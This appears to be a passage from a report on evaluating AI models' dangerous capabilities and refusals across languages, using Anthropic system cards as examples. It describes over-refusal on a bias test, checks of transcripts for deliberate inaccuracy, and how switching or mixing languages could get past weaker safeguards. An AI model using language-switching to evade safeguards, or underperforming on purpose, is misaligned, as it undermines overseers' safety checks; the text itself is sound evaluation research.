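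Refusals can even affect multiple-choice tests if one option lets the model abstain. On a test of social bias, Opus 4.8 correctly answered only 72.1% of the questions whose answers were given in the passage, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of its wrong answers were "cannot be determined", which Anthropic describes as over-refusal. Had the model answered those correctly, it would have scored about 99%. The standard weapons-knowledge questions have no such option, but an evaluator writing a new test in another language should not add one.

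Developers can look for hidden refusals in the transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of such a check. Anthropic took 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only version, and had another Claude model grade them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The same check on translated tests would help developers find refusals that occur in only one language.

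The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on how the developer uses the score. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and applies the matching protections. A misleadingly low score in one language is unlikely to lead Anthropic to remove them. The risk is greater when a developer adds protections only after a test score crosses a threshold.

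### Whether weak capability in a language protects anyone

The case for judging a model by its best language depends on how easily a user can switch to English or translate an answer. If this is always easy, weak capability in Swahili protects no one, and evaluators hardly need to measure it. The argument is strongest for users who read some English or have a good translation tool, and for short answers that are easy to translate. Nawal and colleagues and others tested models that understand most requests in lower-resource languages. The argument is also strong for these models, because they can do the translating themselves.

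Switching to English can also mean facing stronger safeguards. By the estimates in *LSR*, a user who switched from Igala to English would be refused about 90% of the time instead of 35%. This doesn't apply to models that are least safe in English. When the safeguards are stronger in English, the user has to choose between a language in which the model refuses less and one in which it answers better, so the knowledge available in English overstates what the user can easily get.

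That choice may disappear when a conversation mixes languages. In the invented case, the harm rate was about 13% in both English and Swahili. If the model still refused only 60% of the Swahili requests it understood but its answers were as useful as in English, the rate would be 0.83 × 0.40 × 0.83, or about 28%, which is about twice the rate in either language alone. The Frontier Model Forum brief lists mixed-language prompts as a separate source of failure and recommends testing combinations of language, culture and fluency. An evaluator who tests only one language at a time can't rule out this weakness.

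Translation can add errors, which matter more in long technical answers. Suppose an answer contains 20 essential details, and a translation tool preserves each with a probability of 98%. If the errors are independent, the tool preserves all 20 details 67% of the time (0.98^20). At 90% per detail, this falls to 12%. An expert could notice and repair many of the errors, but a beginner might not. Translation errors therefore offer the most protection against people with little training, who might also gain the most from a model's help.

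Some users have no good translation tool for their language, and a model that can't understand their requests can't translate them either. This language barrier may stop a person who works alone and reads no English, but it won't stop a group with one member who reads English, and a state or a well-funded organisation can hire translators. Better translation tools and better models will both weaken this protection.

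Capability scores don't show how much a model adds to what users could do without it. The brief argues that dangerous-capability tests should measure this difference, known as uplift, against baselines built from web searches and reference works in each language. Including a baseline could reverse a conclusion drawn from scores alone. In an invented example, English speakers complete 50% of a task with web search and 70% with the model, while Swahili speakers complete 15% and 50%. The final score is lower in Swahili, but the model adds 35 percentage points there, compared with 20 in English.

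These exceptions are a reason to measure each language separately, but they are too unreliable to justify weaker protections. A release decision should still rest on the highest capability a determined user could reach. A single language's scores are more useful for deciding where to strengthen safeguards and for estimating the uplift to people who use only that language.

A model's highest capability may not be in English, since a user could recover some technical knowledge in Russian or Chinese and then translate it. A developer could therefore take the highest score in any language, much as Anthropic takes the highest score from any snapshot. But testing many languages produces some high scores by luck. If a model is equally accurate in 20 languages and each score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the highest of the 20 will be almost 5 points too high on average. The developer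 should confirm the top result on new questions, ideally ones that experts wrote in that language.

### What developers report by language

To tell weak capability from strong safeguards, readers of a system card would need a refusal rate and a hazardous-capability score for the same language. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 report a good deal about both refusals and hazardous capabilities, but not in a form that lets readers compare the two within a single language.

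| Test | Languages | Results by language | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, both models | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | None, only a pooled rate | Ordinary model, without outer filters |
| Harmless but sensitive requests, both models | The same seven | None, only a pooled rate | Ordinary model, without outer filters |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU), both models | 42 | English and 12 low-resource languages for Opus 4.8, only an average for Opus 5 | Ordinary model |
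| Biological tests, Opus 5 | Not stated | None | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version |
| OSS-Fuzz cyber test, Opus 4.8 | Not stated | None | With and without safeguards |

Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the harmful requests through Anthropic's API and 98.54% in its consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. It refused 0.09% of the harmless requests through the API and 0.47% in the app. These rates pool seven languages, so they could hide a serious weakness in one. For example, if the languages have equal weight, the API rate of 96.34% could come from a rate of 97.5% in six languages and 89.4% in the seventh. Harmful answers would then be about four times as common in the seventh language as in the others.

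None of the seven languages is low-resource. Opus 4.8 averaged 91.6% on general knowledge in high-resource languages other than English, 1.3 points below its English score, so poor language ability is unlikely to explain most of its harmless responses in the seven. The pooled rate is not evidence about Igbo or Yoruba, where Opus 4.8's knowledge scores were lowest and where other models have refused less often.

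The general-knowledge scores can't stand in for hazardous capability either. Anthropic doesn't report virology results by language, so readers can't check whether Opus 5's score of 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test would hold in Korean or Hindi.

The cards are stronger on separating capability from safeguards in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two releases of the same model. Fable 5.1 is public and blocks more requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Because the weights are the same, a difference between their scores should come from the additional safeguards, not from knowledge. However, Mythos 5.1 isn't a helpful-only model, so it may still refuse. Anthropic also gives some outside testers a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

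Running the same comparison in several languages would provide much of the missing evidence. Anthropic already has helpful-only models and safety prompts in seven languages, so it mainly needs a secure way to translate the hazardous tests and people qualified to check the translations. The Apertus developers have come closer to this comparison by running weapons-related tests in more than one language on versions of their models with and without refusal. Neither developer's choices indicate what OpenAI, Google or Meta report by language.
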